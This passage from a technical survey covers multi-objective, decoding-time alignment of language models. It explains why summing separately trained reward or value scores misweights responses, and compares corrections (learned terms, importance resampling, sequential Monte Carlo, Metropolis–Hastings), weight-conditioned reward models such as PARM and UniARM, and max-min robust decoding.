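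The tricky task resembles the a/b example because the best place for the combination is not the best place for either task. The plain sum also failed in simulated physics. A point moving in two dimensions went towards the separate rewards because both separately trained policies preferred that direction, while the corrected values sent it to the shared reward. The plain sum also failed with a robot arm, a jumping ball and an ant with eight controllable joints. Hunt and colleagues designed these tasks to be difficult for the plain sum, so the results show how bad the error can be, not how often it occurs.

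Hunt and colleagues also considered generalised policy improvement, which works without the correction. It evaluates each existing policy on the combined reward and scores each action by the highest of these values. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as every policy it started from. In the a/b example, a model guided only towards helpfulness earns an average harmlessness reward of 0.24 after a and 1.76 after b, so its values do distinguish the two. The method picks b with probability 0.68, somewhat more than the optimal 0.61. With k objectives, it would need k² value functions, one for each reward under each separately guided model. It also performed poorly on the tricky task in the grid.

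### MAVIS and the sum of separate optima

MAVIS tries to learn the optimal value for each objective, then adds these values using the user's weights. Carleton and colleagues correctly show that, for whole responses, p_w is proportional to the product of the separately optimal distributions, each raised to the power of its weight. They then apply the same form to individual tokens without the correction term. Their theorem on repeated refitting covers each reward separately, but not the weighted sum of values.

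In the a/b example, MAVIS would choose a and b equally often even with perfect soft values for each objective. More rounds of training would not change that, because each round samples text guided by one objective and scores it with the same objective's reward. The small KL penalty in MAVIS's training would not help either, because even with no penalty, each objective's value would be 1.76 after either opening.

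The helpfulness and harmlessness values also describe text from two different models, one guided for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, so their weighted sum is generally not the value of any single model's text.

MAVIS still performed well against models trained for specific weights. Carleton and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 7B model for each weight setting, in steps of 0.2, using 10,000 training prompts and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They report that MAVIS's Pareto front matched or exceeded that of the fine-tuned models on 100 test prompts. If the error in the sum had been severe on such prompts, MAVIS would probably have fallen behind at intermediate weights.

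The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because MAVIS also beat PPO on most single objectives. Those involve no combination error, so a general advantage over PPO could hide a loss in the middle of the front. PPO is also approximate, and a model it trains need not be close to p_w. A more direct test would keep the base model, the value model and beta fixed, and compare the sum of separately learned values with one value function trained on the weighted reward for a particular choice of weights. Any remaining difference would come mostly from summing the values.

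Problems are most likely at equal weights, because the approximate gap is proportional to w_1 × w_2, which peaks when both weights are 0.5. MAVIS's guidance for helpfulness and harmlessness was also strongest near the middle of the Pareto front.

### When the error is small

Weakening the guidance by raising beta reduces the error faster than it reduces the intended effect. The program divides scores by beta, and the missing variance terms already contain a factor of 1 / beta. At large beta, the error in a candidate's log-probability therefore shrinks as 1 / beta^2, while the effect of the rewards shrinks as 1 / beta. In the a/b example, the error in the log-odds of b is 0.43 at beta = 1, 0.12 at beta = 2 and 0.03 at beta = 4.

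Unequal weights also shrink the gap between the sum of soft values and the exact value. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is approximately 36% of its size at equal weights. Hunt and colleagues use the same proportion, 4 × w_1 × w_2, in a shortcut that estimates the correction at all weights from the correction at equal weights. They derive the proportion by assuming that the separate policies are bell curves of equal width, and the shortcut worked in most of their tasks.

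Independence between the rewards helps less. If the rewards are nearly independent among the completions of every candidate, the covariances, which separate training cannot supply, are close to zero. The combined soft value is then roughly the sum of the soft values of the weighted rewards, w_i r_i. However, the soft value of w_i r_i is smaller than w_i times the soft value of r_i unless the reward is constant or the weight is 0 or 1. Suppose a third opening, c, leads to each of the four combinations of 2 and 0 with equal probability. At beta = 1 and equal weights, its combined soft value is 1.24, while the weighted sum of base-policy values is 1 and MAVIS's rule with perfect soft values gives 1.43. To get 1.24 from separate values, a developer would need the soft value of each objective at a penalty of beta / w_i, which changes whenever the user changes the weights.

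The error also shrinks near the end of a response, where few completions remain and their rewards vary little, so all the values converge on the actual reward. The sum is more likely to be inaccurate at early tokens, probably most often in the openings of answers to borderline requests. An opening such as "Sure, here is how" may lead to completions that trade helpfulness against harmlessness, while one that proposes an alternative may lead to completions that are good or bad on both. For an ordinary recipe request, harmlessness probably varies so little that the sum is almost exact.

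A developer can check this on real prompts by having the base model write 100 completions for each of a few likely openings and scoring them all with the reward models for every objective. The variance of each reward and the correlation between the rewards give an approximate correction for each opening. With 100 completions, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1. If the corrections are nearly equal across openings, they cancel. If they differ by more than beta, the error changes the odds between two openings by a factor of more than e, and it is probably worth adding a correction term, resampling, or training a single model with the weights as input. The check becomes unreliable when beta is small compared with the spread of the rewards, because the soft value then depends on rare completions that a sample of 100 may miss.

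## Correcting the combined distribution by extra terms or resampling

A developer can correct the summed scores while keeping the separately trained scoring models. One way is to add a learned correction to each candidate token's score, so that the program picks every token with the right probability. The other is to generate several responses and use the token-level normalisers to choose which one to return.

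### A learned correction term

For exact soft values, the error in the sum is the gap described in the previous section. Hunt and colleagues show that this gap follows a recursion, so a network can learn it without anyone listing the completions. For two objectives, with s as the prompt plus the text so far, the recursion for text is

C(s) = −beta × log(sum over next tokens z of p_1(z | s)^w_1 × p_2(z | s)^w_2 × exp(−C(s, z) / beta))

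Here p_i is the next-token distribution of the optimal model for objective i, and C is zero for a finished response. The exact combined soft value is w_1 S_1(s) + w_2 S_2(s) − C(s). In the a/b example at beta = 1, C is 0.434 after a and 0 after b. The correction lowers a's score from 1.434 to 1, and the probability that the program starts with b is then 0.607, which matches p_w.

Training the correction works much like training CD-Q. The targets depend only on the separately optimal models, so training needs no new reward labels. But the correction fixes only the error from summing the scores. If the separate scores are poor estimates of soft values, as base-policy values often are, their errors remain.

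The correction C changes with the weights, so the network must take them as an input. In steps of 0.1, two objectives have 11 possible weight settings, three have 66 and five have 1,001. Hunt and colleagues say that the correction becomes significantly harder to estimate with more than two tasks. They also consider a network that takes the weights as input and learns the combined value directly, which requires observing every task's reward during training. That can be an obstacle in robotics, but a developer who has a reward model for each objective can score any response on all of them, so avoiding this requirement has little benefit.

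### Reweighting complete responses

GenARM's rule in effect divides p_w(y | x) by the product of the token-level normalisers, N_1 × N_2 × … × N_T, so weighting each response by that product cancels the error. Sampling-importance-resampling (SIR) generates M responses with the ordinary rule, records their normalisers, and returns one response with probability proportional to its weight.

In the a/b example, the product of the normalisers is 0.162 for responses that start with a and 0.25 for those that start with b. The ordinary rule produces both openings equally often, so b's weighted share is 0.25 / (0.162 + 0.25) = 0.607.

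*Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) studies this identity for policy mixing, where −log N_t is the weighted average of the KL divergences from the mixed next-token distribution to each policy's own. A response loses weight at every token where the policies disagree, so openings like a are worth less than they first appear.

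They also point out two practical mistakes. A program that adds the networks' raw outputs instead of their log-probabilities draws the same tokens but computes the wrong normalisers. If the program truncates only the combined probabilities, for example to the most likely tokens, the correction is invalid, because reweighting cannot recover responses that the program never generates. If it first applies the same truncation to every model, the correction is valid for the truncated models, not the original ones.

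Prefix value functions need a longer formula, because the ordinary rule counts a value at every token and p_w counts the reward only once. Let U be the weighted sum of the values of a prefix and R the weighted reward of the finished response. The weight is

N_1 × … × N_T × exp((R − U(y_1) − U(y_1, y_2) − … − U(y_1 … y_T)) / beta)

With base-policy values in the a/b example, this gives 2.718 after a and 4.195 after b, which again restores 0.607. If the developer takes R from the reward models instead of the value functions, the weights also correct errors in the value functions.

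### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

SIR selects only after every response is complete, so it generates full responses even from poor openings. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) selects during generation. It keeps M partial responses, known as particles, extends each by one token, and multiplies its weight by the new normaliser. When the weights become too uneven, the program draws M particles from the current set in proportion to their weights and resets all the weights to be equal. Heavily weighted particles are copied and light ones tend to disappear. A common rule is to resample when the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights, falls below half of M.

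Plain SMC learns that an opening was bad only when the disagreement appears. If that happens 50 tokens later, resampling may already have discarded the better openings. A twist function F(s) estimates in advance what the rest of the response will contribute. For a frozen base model guided by rewards, the program draws token z with probability proportional to p0(z | s) × F(s, z) and multiplies the particle's weight by

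(sum over tokens z of p0(z | s) × F(s, z)) / F(s)

The ideal twist is exp(combined soft value / beta). With this twist, the factor is always 1, so all particles have equal weight and a single particle is enough.

Value-guided decoding already uses a twist, exp(U / beta), but without the weights or resampling. In policy mixing, the product already includes the scores of earlier tokens, so the twist covers only future tokens. Kurennoy and colleagues show that with two exactly optimal policies, −beta times the log of the ideal twist is the counterpart of Hunt and colleagues' correction. A developer with an imperfect trained correction C can therefore use exp(−C / beta) as a twist and use the weights to remove the remaining error.

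The weights are valid for any positive twist, but a poor twist can start the program further from the target than the ordinary rule would. Kurennoy and colleagues credit learned twists for language models to Zhao and colleagues, but use SMC without one in their own experiments.

### Metropolis–Hastings over complete responses

Independence Metropolis–Hastings (MH) uses the same responses and weights as SIR but a different selection rule:

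1. Generate M responses independently with the ordinary token-level rule and record each one's weight.
2. Take the first response as the current one.
3. Compare the next response with the current one. If its weight is higher, switch to it. If not, switch with probability equal to the new weight divided by the current weight.
4. Repeat step 3 until no responses are left, and return the current one.

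Gareev and colleagues had already used this procedure on text. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for any M, its output is at least as close to the target as SIR's. In the a/b example, the program always moves from a to b and moves from b to a 65% of the time. The probability that the returned response starts with b is:

| Responses generated | SIR | MH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
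| 2 | 0.553 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.572 | 0.603 |
| 4 | 0.581 | 0.606 |

The target is 0.607.

The proof uses the fact that both rules depend only on the weights. Among responses of equal weight, both keep the target's proportions, so it is enough to compare how often each rule returns each weight.

The next step is to run both rules on the same random numbers. Each response j, with weight r_j, gets a random number U_j between 0 and 1, and we let E_j = −log(1 − U_j). Returning the response with the smallest E_j / r_j is equivalent to SIR. Returning the one with the smallest U_j / r_j gives the same output distribution as MH, which can be shown by induction on the number of responses. Suppose MH picks i and SIR picks a different response j. Then U_i / r_i is below U_j / r_j, while E_i / r_i is above E_j / r_j, so E_i / U_i exceeds E_j / U_j. Since −log(1 − u) / u grows with u, U_i is larger than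 U_j. But U_i / r_i is smaller than U_j / r_j, so r_i is larger than r_j. So whenever the rules disagree, MH returns the response with the higher weight.

With a limited number of responses, MH returns high-weight responses less often than the target would, and SIR returns them even less often. By convexity, MH is therefore at least as close to the target as SIR under a family of distance measures that includes KL in both directions and total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any set of responses.

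Kurennoy and colleagues tested the methods on artificial problems small enough to enumerate, with three random policies and a four-token vocabulary. Each correction had a budget equal to nine complete responses. The table gives the estimated total variation from the target:

| Method | 6 tokens | 6 tokens, sharper policies | 10 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary token-level rule | 0.238 | 0.516 | 0.302 |
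| SIR | 0.030 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| SMC, resampling when weights are uneven | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
| MH | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Highest weight of nine | 0.472 | 0.215 | 0.412 |

Returning the response with the highest weight was worse than no correction in two of the three cases, because the target distribution also includes lower-weight responses. Metropolis-Hastings (MH) beat sampling importance resampling (SIR) on all 23 problems tested, but sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) beat MH on one problem with sharp policies.

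MH's advantage over SIR was tiny with real models. The researchers trained two versions of Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model, one for accurate answers to maths problems and one for short answers. They enumerated four-token continuations of 50 problems. With nine candidates, the average difference between MH and SIR in KL divergence from the target was less than 0.0002.

### How many responses a long text needs

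Neither SIR nor MH can return a response that the ordinary rule did not generate. In the earlier example where base-policy values undervalue opening A, guidance at beta = 0.2 starts only one response in 135 with A, although the exact rule would choose A about 60% of the time. At least one of nine responses starts with A 6.5% of the time, so no rule that selects among those nine can return A more often than that.

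Kurennoy and colleagues show that the number of responses needed can grow exponentially with length, and that in this regime no other rule for choosing among independent responses does better than MH in the limit. The logarithm of the number is roughly the KL divergence from the target to the ordinary rule's output. One a/b choice adds 0.023 to this divergence, so a text with 200 independent choices of this kind would need about 100 responses, and one with 500 would need about 100,000, with some error remaining even then. Correcting each choice as it arises avoids this exponential growth, which is the main reason to prefer a learned correction or a twist for long answers, despite MH's good results on short problems.

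We can use the recorded weights to prove that MH or SIR has improved on the ordinary rule, but not that the remaining error is small, since the sample may be missing a high-weight response.

### The cost of each repair

The table gives the number of model passes per token of the returned response, with k scoring models that each score the whole vocabulary in one pass. M is the number of responses or particles.

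| Method | Extra training | Base model | Scoring models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rule | None | 1 | k |
| Learned correction | One model covering all weights | 1 | k + 1 |
| SIR or MH | None | M | M × k |
| SMC without a twist | None | M | M × k |
| SMC with a learned twist | One model covering all weights | M | M × (k + 1) |

With a 7B base model and three 7B reward models, each token takes 28 units of computation, where one unit is a pass through a billion parameters. Adding a 7B correction model raises this to 35. Metropolis-Hastings (MH) takes 84 units with three responses and 252 with nine. Single-output value functions need many more scoring passes, but they can serve as the twist themselves.

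Waiting time grows more slowly than the number of responses because they run in parallel. In the maths test on one NVIDIA H200 GPU, Kurennoy and colleagues found that generating three responses instead of one added 16% to 20% to the average wait, and nine added 29% to 35%. They timed one prompt at a time, but on a busy server the extra tokens would still take up capacity. With SIR or MH, the user also sees nothing until the program has chosen a response.

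### Evidence that exact correction may not pay

On the full maths problems, MH with 17 responses raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points over the ordinary rule and shortened answers by 16 to 42 tokens. A majority vote among the same 17 responses was 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate than MH, but its answers were longer.

The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were worse. Kurennoy and colleagues trained one policy for each objective on HH-RLHF conversations and scored the output with the reward models that had supplied the training labels. At equal weights, MH with 17 responses lowered helpfulness from 1.80 to 1.69 and raised harmlessness from −1.04 to −0.95, so the weighted reward fell from 0.379 to 0.368. At a helpfulness weight of 0.75, the weighted reward fell from 1.184 to 1.115. At a helpfulness weight of 0.25, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

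The weighted reward can fall even when the correction works. The target maximises reward minus a KL penalty, so a closer match to it can have a lower reward. The policies are also imperfect, and the correction moves the output towards their exact product, including their errors. Kurennoy and colleagues construct a case where every additional response brings the output closer to that product and further from the true optimum.

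Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, measured the gap against a policy trained directly on the combined reward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B separately on 20 rewards computed from the text, such as vocabulary diversity and readability, and mixed the resulting policies. For three combined rewards at two guidance strengths, they generated 64 responses of up to 96 tokens to each of 16 prompts and reweighted them by their normalisers:

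| Rewards combined | Strength | Change in reward | Effective responses out of 64 | KL from ordinary rule to exact product | Distance to trained policy, ordinary rule | Distance to trained policy, exact product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | +0.02 | 34 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | −0.02 | 31 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.00 | 22 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | +0.02 | 13 | 1.48 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
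| 8 | 1 | −0.03 | 13 | 1.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | −0.03 | 7 | 2.72 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The reward change is in standard deviations. Distances are KL divergences from the trained policy, divided by the unguided model's KL divergence from that policy. The exact product was further from the trained policy in all six settings, significantly in five, and the reward hardly changed. The token-by-token error reached a KL divergence of 2.72 per response, but removing it brought no benefit on this test.

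The result is a reason for caution about reward and value guidance, but it is not conclusive because both papers mix whole fine-tuned policies. The policy that Hamidieh and colleagues trained is also not p_w, because their training method divides each reward by its standard deviation within a prompt. Distance from that policy is therefore a poor test of how well a program samples p_w. The near-zero change in reward is more relevant, but readability and vocabulary diversity need not conflict as sharply as helpfulness and harmlessness, where the opening words can commit a response to answering or refusing. At the strongest setting, the 64 responses per prompt also had an effective sample size of only about seven.

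Value guidance may gain more from reweighting than policy mixing does. Base-policy values are inexact even for a single objective, and reweighting corrects that error along with the error in the sum. Value guidance can also use the reward models' scores for finished responses, whereas policy mixing has only the policies' own probabilities. The proof that MH is at least as good as SIR applies here too, because it depends only on the weights. Neither paper tested this case.

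A developer can run Hamidieh and colleagues' check on a guided model before adding correction to the deployed system. The check needs 64 responses to each of a few dozen prompts, their recorded normalisers, and one pass of each reward model over the finished text. If the reweighted average reward, minus the KL penalty, is no better than the ordinary average, generating several responses for every user is unlikely to be worth the extra computation.

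## Training a single reward model that takes the weights as input

A developer can train one reward model that takes the preference weights as input, instead of adding up separate scores. Lin and colleagues built PARM, an autoregressive reward model of this kind. Its parameters change with the preference weights, so a user who wants 70% helpfulness gets a slightly different reward model from a user who wants 30%.

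Lin and colleagues object to GenARM's separate models for two reasons. Running k models for every token takes a lot of compute. The models are also trained independently, so conflicts between objectives appear only when the program adds the scores, and the text may not match the weights the user asked for.

### An adapter that depends on the weights

A network with billions of parameters is too large for a handful of weights to set each parameter directly. Lin and colleagues start from LoRA, which keeps each matrix θ0 of the original network and adds a product B × A to it. B has r columns and A has r rows, with r much smaller than the size of θ0. PARM puts a small r × r matrix W between them and makes it depend on the preference weights w:

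θ(w) = θ0 + s × B × W(w) × A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. The added term has two parts:

B × W(w) × A = B_1 × W_1 × A_1 + B_2 × W_2(w) × A_2

The first part is the same for every user and is meant to capture what the objectives have in common. The second part changes with the weights. A single linear layer produces W_2(w), which amounts to

W_2(w) = w_1 M_1 + … + w_k M_k

with one learned matrix M_i per objective. At equal weights on two objectives, the reward model's parameters therefore lie halfway between those for helpfulness alone and those for harmlessness alone. This is weight merging inside a small reward model, except that training also covers the mixtures.

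Lin and colleagues argue that the middle matrix makes the adapter more expressive. Let b_i be the columns of B and a_j the rows of A. Plain LoRA adds the r products b_1 a_1 + … + b_r a_r, while B × W × A adds all r² products b_i a_j, each with its own coefficient W_ij. They prove that these r² products are linearly independent if B and A both have rank r. Suppose a combination of them with coefficients c_ij equals zero. Because the b_i are independent, c_i1 a_1 + … + c_ir a_r must be zero for every i, and because the a_j are independent, every c_ij must be zero. With r = 4, W can change the weights in 16 directions instead of 4.

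At any single weight setting, B × W × A equals (B × W) × A, which is an ordinary LoRA adapter with a different B. The extra directions matter only because the same B and A must be used for every weight setting.

The adapter takes little storage. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with both parts at rank 4 and three objectives, B and A have 65,536 parameters and the small matrices have 64. Three separate LoRA adapters of rank 8 would need about three times as many. But separate adapters can share the same frozen reward network, which is far larger than any of them, so the single adapter saves little total storage.

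### The training loop

PARM uses GenARM's loss for each objective and repeats these steps:

1. Draw random preference weights that sum to 1.
2. Compute the reward model's parameters for those weights.
3. For each objective, draw a batch of preference pairs with that objective's labels and compute the loss.
4. Multiply each loss by its objective's weight, add the results, and update the adapter by gradient descent.

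The adapter learns to minimise w_1 L_1 + … + w_k L_k for all weights at once, where L_i is the loss on objective i's labels. To generate text, the program computes the parameters for the user's weights and runs the reward model once per token. It then multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by q_w^(1/beta), where q_w is the reward model's distribution at those weights.

Training a single reward model doesn't necessarily take less compute than training k separate ones. Each step computes k losses, and in their test on helpfulness and harmlessness, Lin and colleagues made two passes over the data for PARM and one for each GenARM model.

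They also point out that minimising a weighted sum of losses gives a Pareto-optimal solution. The solution is Pareto-optimal in how well the reward model predicts the labels for each objective, which doesn't guarantee that the guided text lies on the Pareto front of rewards.

### Which parts of the adapter matter

Lin and colleagues compared three adapters of similar size on helpfulness and harmlessness, with Alpaca-7B as the base model. SVD-LoRA, the adapter from *Panacea*, is a special case in which W is diagonal, so the weights can only scale a few fixed directions.

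| Adapter | HV | MIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVD-LoRA, rank 8 | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| Weight-dependent part only, rank 8 | 104.42 | 2.38 |
| Shared and weight-dependent parts, rank 4 each | 113.38 | 2.59 |

Going from SVD-LoRA to a full middle matrix mostly improved MIP, which fits the argument about expressiveness. The shared part accounts for most of the gain in HV, which expressiveness can't explain. Because the weights sum to 1, a block that appears in every matrix M_i stays constant whatever the weights are. The rank-8 adapter without a shared part can therefore represent everything the full version can, but it scored 9 points lower. The separate shared part probably makes training easier.

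The separately trained GenARM models had an HV of 99.34 on this task, so a jointly trained model with a weaker adapter scored only slightly higher. Most of PARM's gain in HV depends on the adapter's design as well as on joint training.

### Three objectives and the measured speed-up

In the harder test, a reward model trained from TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat guided a frozen Llama-2-7B-Chat on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Lin and colleagues trained on 10,000 samples from HH-RLHF and tested on 1,000, using three public reward models to score the results. The policy mixing here is the weak-to-strong form, in which small DPO models guide the large one. Times are for generating 512 tokens on one NVIDIA A40 GPU.

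| Method | HV | MIP | Seconds | Trained parameters (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy mixing, weak-to-strong | 42.92 | 0.92 | 58.98 | 4.59 |
| GenARM | 44.38 | 0.93 | 48.39 | 4.59 |
| PARM | 82.12 | 1.42 | 38.96 | 1.53 |

PARM's HV was 85% higher than GenARM's. This is limited evidence about three-way trade-offs, because only six of the 36 weight settings gave all three objectives a nonzero weight. Some of PARM's lead may also come from GenARM's scores being on mismatched scales. Lin and colleagues trained the three GenARM models with the same beta_r and added their scores with the plain weights, whereas Xu and colleagues had used a different beta_r for each objective and given harmlessness larger coefficients.

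Lin and colleagues say that a single reward model makes inference k times faster. With k = 3, the measured factor was 48.39 / 38.96 = 1.24. The two timings differ by two passes of the small model, so each small model takes about 4.7 seconds and the base model takes the remaining 34.2. PARM cuts the guidance from 14.1 seconds to 4.7 but can't touch the 34.2. If g is the time for one reward model and b the time for the base model, the speed-up is

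(b + k × g) / (b + g)

This factor approaches k only when the base model is much faster than the reward models, the opposite of the situation in weak-to-strong guidance. With these timings, even ten objectives would give a factor of only 2.1. Timings this close are also sensitive to software. Lin and colleagues count the same number of networks for policy mixing as for GenARM, yet policy mixing took 22% longer.

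Requests with different weights are harder to process in one batch with PARM than with GenARM. The server has to apply a different W_2(w) for each request, and it can't merge the adapter into the network's main matrices unless every request in the batch has the same weights.

### UniARM

In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) keep the shared part of PARM's adapter and replace the weight-dependent part. They argue that PARM's shared part picks up features specific to individual objectives while its weight-dependent part misses some of them, which makes the reward respond erratically to the weights. They call this feature entanglement.

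UniARM starts from a one-sentence description of each objective, such as an instruction that the response should be cheerful and amusing. The reward model's embedding layer, which turns text into vectors, converts each description into a vector o_i, and the weights average these into o = w_1 o_1 + … + w_k o_k. For an input h to one of the network's matrices, the shared part computes

h′ = (θ0 + B_1 × W_1 × A_1) × h

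and the averaged description then scales and shifts each element of the result:

output = (1 + γ) × h′ + η, with γ = B_2 × W_γ × A_2 × o and η = B_2 × W_η × A_2 × o

In PARM, the weight-dependent part processes the text and adds its own features. In UniARM, that part doesn't receive the text as input and can only strengthen, weaken or offset features that the shared part has already computed. UniARM's parameter count also stays the same regardless of the number of objectives.

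UniARM adds a loss on an overall preference label to PARM's weighted sum of losses. To make the label, reward models score both responses in a pair, and the response with the higher total, weighted by w, is labeled as preferred. The added loss is multiplied by 0.5 on the safety task and 0.2 on the three-objective task.

Xie and colleagues reran GenARM and PARM for comparison. Each cell gives HV and then MIP:

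| Test (each with a 7B reward model) | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B, two objectives | 97.68 / 1.78 | 108.95 / 2.75 | 129.16 / 3.58 |
| Alpaca-65B, two objectives | 111.72 / 1.99 | 120.85 / 3.52 | 131.81 / 3.76 |
| Tulu-2-13B, three objectives | 97.37 / 1.07 | 119.16 / 1.21 | 125.62 / 1.34 |

The reruns show how much these scores vary between laboratories. On Alpaca-7B, GenARM's MIP was 0.80 in Lin and colleagues' test and 1.78 in the reruns, which used the same training settings and a shorter limit on response length. That difference is larger than UniARM's lead over PARM in MIP. HV was steadier. PARM's HV changed by 4% between the two papers, much less than UniARM's 18.5% lead on Alpaca-7B. On the larger base models, the lead in HV shrinks to 9.1% and 5.4%.

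In an ablation on Alpaca-7B, the scale-and-shift part alone gave an HV of 99.52, below PARM. Adding the shared part raised it to 123.53, so the new adapter beat PARM without the extra loss on the overall label. Adding that loss raised HV to 129.16.

The evidence that entanglement is the cause is weaker and inconclusive, because it comes from only two prompts. In one, Xie and colleagues asked PARM and UniARM how to vandalise a classroom. As the helpfulness weight fell from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.4, PARM's helpfulness score rose from 3.8 to 11.1 and then dropped to −3.6, while UniARM's fell from 2.7 to 1.6 to 0.8. But in the other example, UniARM's helpfulness score rose from −0.4 to 2.7 as the weight fell from 0.6 to 0.4.

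With 7B reward models, a 13B base model and three objectives, UniARM and PARM each took 8.69 seconds to generate 128 tokens. GenARM took 18.61 seconds, 2.1 times as long. This ratio is higher than in Lin and colleagues' test because the reward models here are more than half the size of the base model.

### The combined reward that joint training learns

Joint training could in principle remove the error of the sum, because the model sees all the labels together. But PARM's loss doesn't train it on the weighted sum of rewards. Take a pair of responses whose rewards differ by d_i on objective i, so that raters who judge by that objective prefer the first response with probability σ(d_i). The weighted sum differs by w_1 d_1 + … + w_k d_k. PARM's loss for the pair is lowest at the difference d that satisfies

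σ(d) = w_1 σ(d_1) + … + w_k σ(d_k)

The model averages the probabilities, as if a share w_i of the raters cared only about objective i. When the differences are small, this is nearly the same as the weighted sum. When they are large, it is not:

| Helpfulness difference | Harmlessness difference | Weights | Weighted sum | PARM's target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
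| 4 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.14 |

In the third row, the first response is overwhelmingly more helpful, but PARM's target is almost the same as in the second row. A probability can't exceed 1, so a very strong preference counts little more than a fairly strong one. In the last row, the two rules pick different responses. Chen and colleagues, who replace the weighted sum with a game between objectives, argue that jointly trained reward models may ignore conflicts. Averaging is one way this can happen, since two strong and opposite preferences with equal weights produce the same target as no preference.

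UniARM's overall label partly corrects this because it follows the sign of the weighted sum. In the last row, with the extra loss at 0.5, the target becomes 0.59, so the model scores the correct response higher, but by too much. Training on the probability σ(w_1 d_1 + … + w_k d_k) itself would be more exact, but neither PARM nor UniARM does this. A developer can compute that probability if the reward models are on the Bradley-Terry scale.

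The a/b example from the discussion of the sum shows how much of the error disappears. Opening b leads to an ending that is either good on both objectives or bad on both, and opening a leads to endings that are each good on only one. The table gives the probability of starting with b at equal weights, assuming perfect training, a beta_r of 1, and the same number of comparisons between every pair of responses.

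| Beta | Exact (p_w) | Separate models | One model trained on the weighted sum | One model trained with PARM's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.584 |
| 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.664 |

A single model can distinguish a from b, which separate models can't, because its probability for b already reflects that one ending scores well on both objectives. Joint training therefore removes the part of the error that comes from learning each reward separately. At beta = 0.5, even a model trained on the weighted sum falls short of the exact answer, because PARM keeps GenARM's decoding rule and still normalises at every token. PARM's loss adds a further error because it trains the model on a different reward.

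HV and MIP can't separate these effects from the other differences between GenARM and PARM. Comparing the two methods at the ends of the weight range would help, because all the weight there is on one objective and nothing is summed. Any lead PARM has there comes from better training, and only its additional lead at mixed weights can come from handling the objectives together.

### The price of a new objective

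Carleton and colleagues object that a developer must retrain a model like PARM to add an objective. A fourth objective needs its own labels, a matrix M_4, and training over mixtures of all four, which may change the shared part in ways that affect behaviour on the first three. With separate models, the developer trains one more and leaves the others unchanged. UniARM's text descriptions are unlikely to avoid this retraining, because a model that has seen only two or three descriptions has little basis for interpreting a new one.

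Separate models also have a drawback. *MATO* (2026) criticizes all token-level guidance for needing a new reward model for each new preference. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar et al., 2026) reports switching objectives in 0.05 milliseconds, without training, by swapping the reward models that score candidate continuations. This works for any objective that already has a reward model.

Carleton and colleagues trained a single value model with three outputs to imitate their separate value models. This is a compromise between separate models and one that takes the weights as input, because a single network scores all the objectives but the program still applies the weights afterwards. The three-output model earned a higher combined reward than weight merging at five of six weight settings. Adding an objective would require training another separate value model and repeating the imitation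 step.

The MAVIS paper compared MAVIS directly with PARM on Alpaca-7B, using 100 of the prompts from PARM's own test. The comparison used double PARM's guidance strength and a sampling temperature of 1 instead of PARM's default of 0. MAVIS used value models of about 1.1 billion parameters, while PARM's reward model had seven billion. With all the weight on one objective, MAVIS earned 36% more reward for helpfulness and 22% more for harmlessness, both at a lower KL divergence from the base model. At equal weights, a Qwen 2.5 72B judge preferred MAVIS in 52% of 200 comparisons, essentially a tie. The error from adding values together could explain why the advantage disappeared at equal weights, since MAVIS adds nothing together when one objective has all the weight. However, a judge's verdicts and reward scores aren't directly comparable.

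## Combining objectives by rules other than a fixed weighted sum

A weighted sum requires known weights and scores on a common scale, and it lets a large enough gain on one objective offset any loss on another. It is therefore the wrong rule when nobody knows the weights, when the scores have no common unit, or when one objective must stay above a certain level.

### Maximising the worst objective

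Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, deal with unknown weights by steering for the least favourable ones. Their method, RMOD, uses one base-policy value function per objective, and at each block of tokens z it solves

max over p, min over w: E_p[w_1 V_1(z) + … + w_k V_k(z)] − beta × KL(p || p0)

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For any given p, the minimum puts all the weight on the objective with the lowest average value. The program therefore raises the worst average as far as the KL penalty allows.

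The expression is linear in w and concave in p, so the order of the max and the min doesn't matter. For fixed weights, the best p is the usual one, proportional to p0(z) × exp(weighted value / beta). Substituting it leaves a problem in the weights alone:

w* = the weights that minimise log E0[exp((w_1 V_1(z) + … + w_k V_k(z)) / beta)]

This is a convex problem with only k unknowns, and solving it takes no further model passes. At the solution, all objectives with nonzero weight have the same average value under the guided model, and those with zero weight have an average value at least as high.

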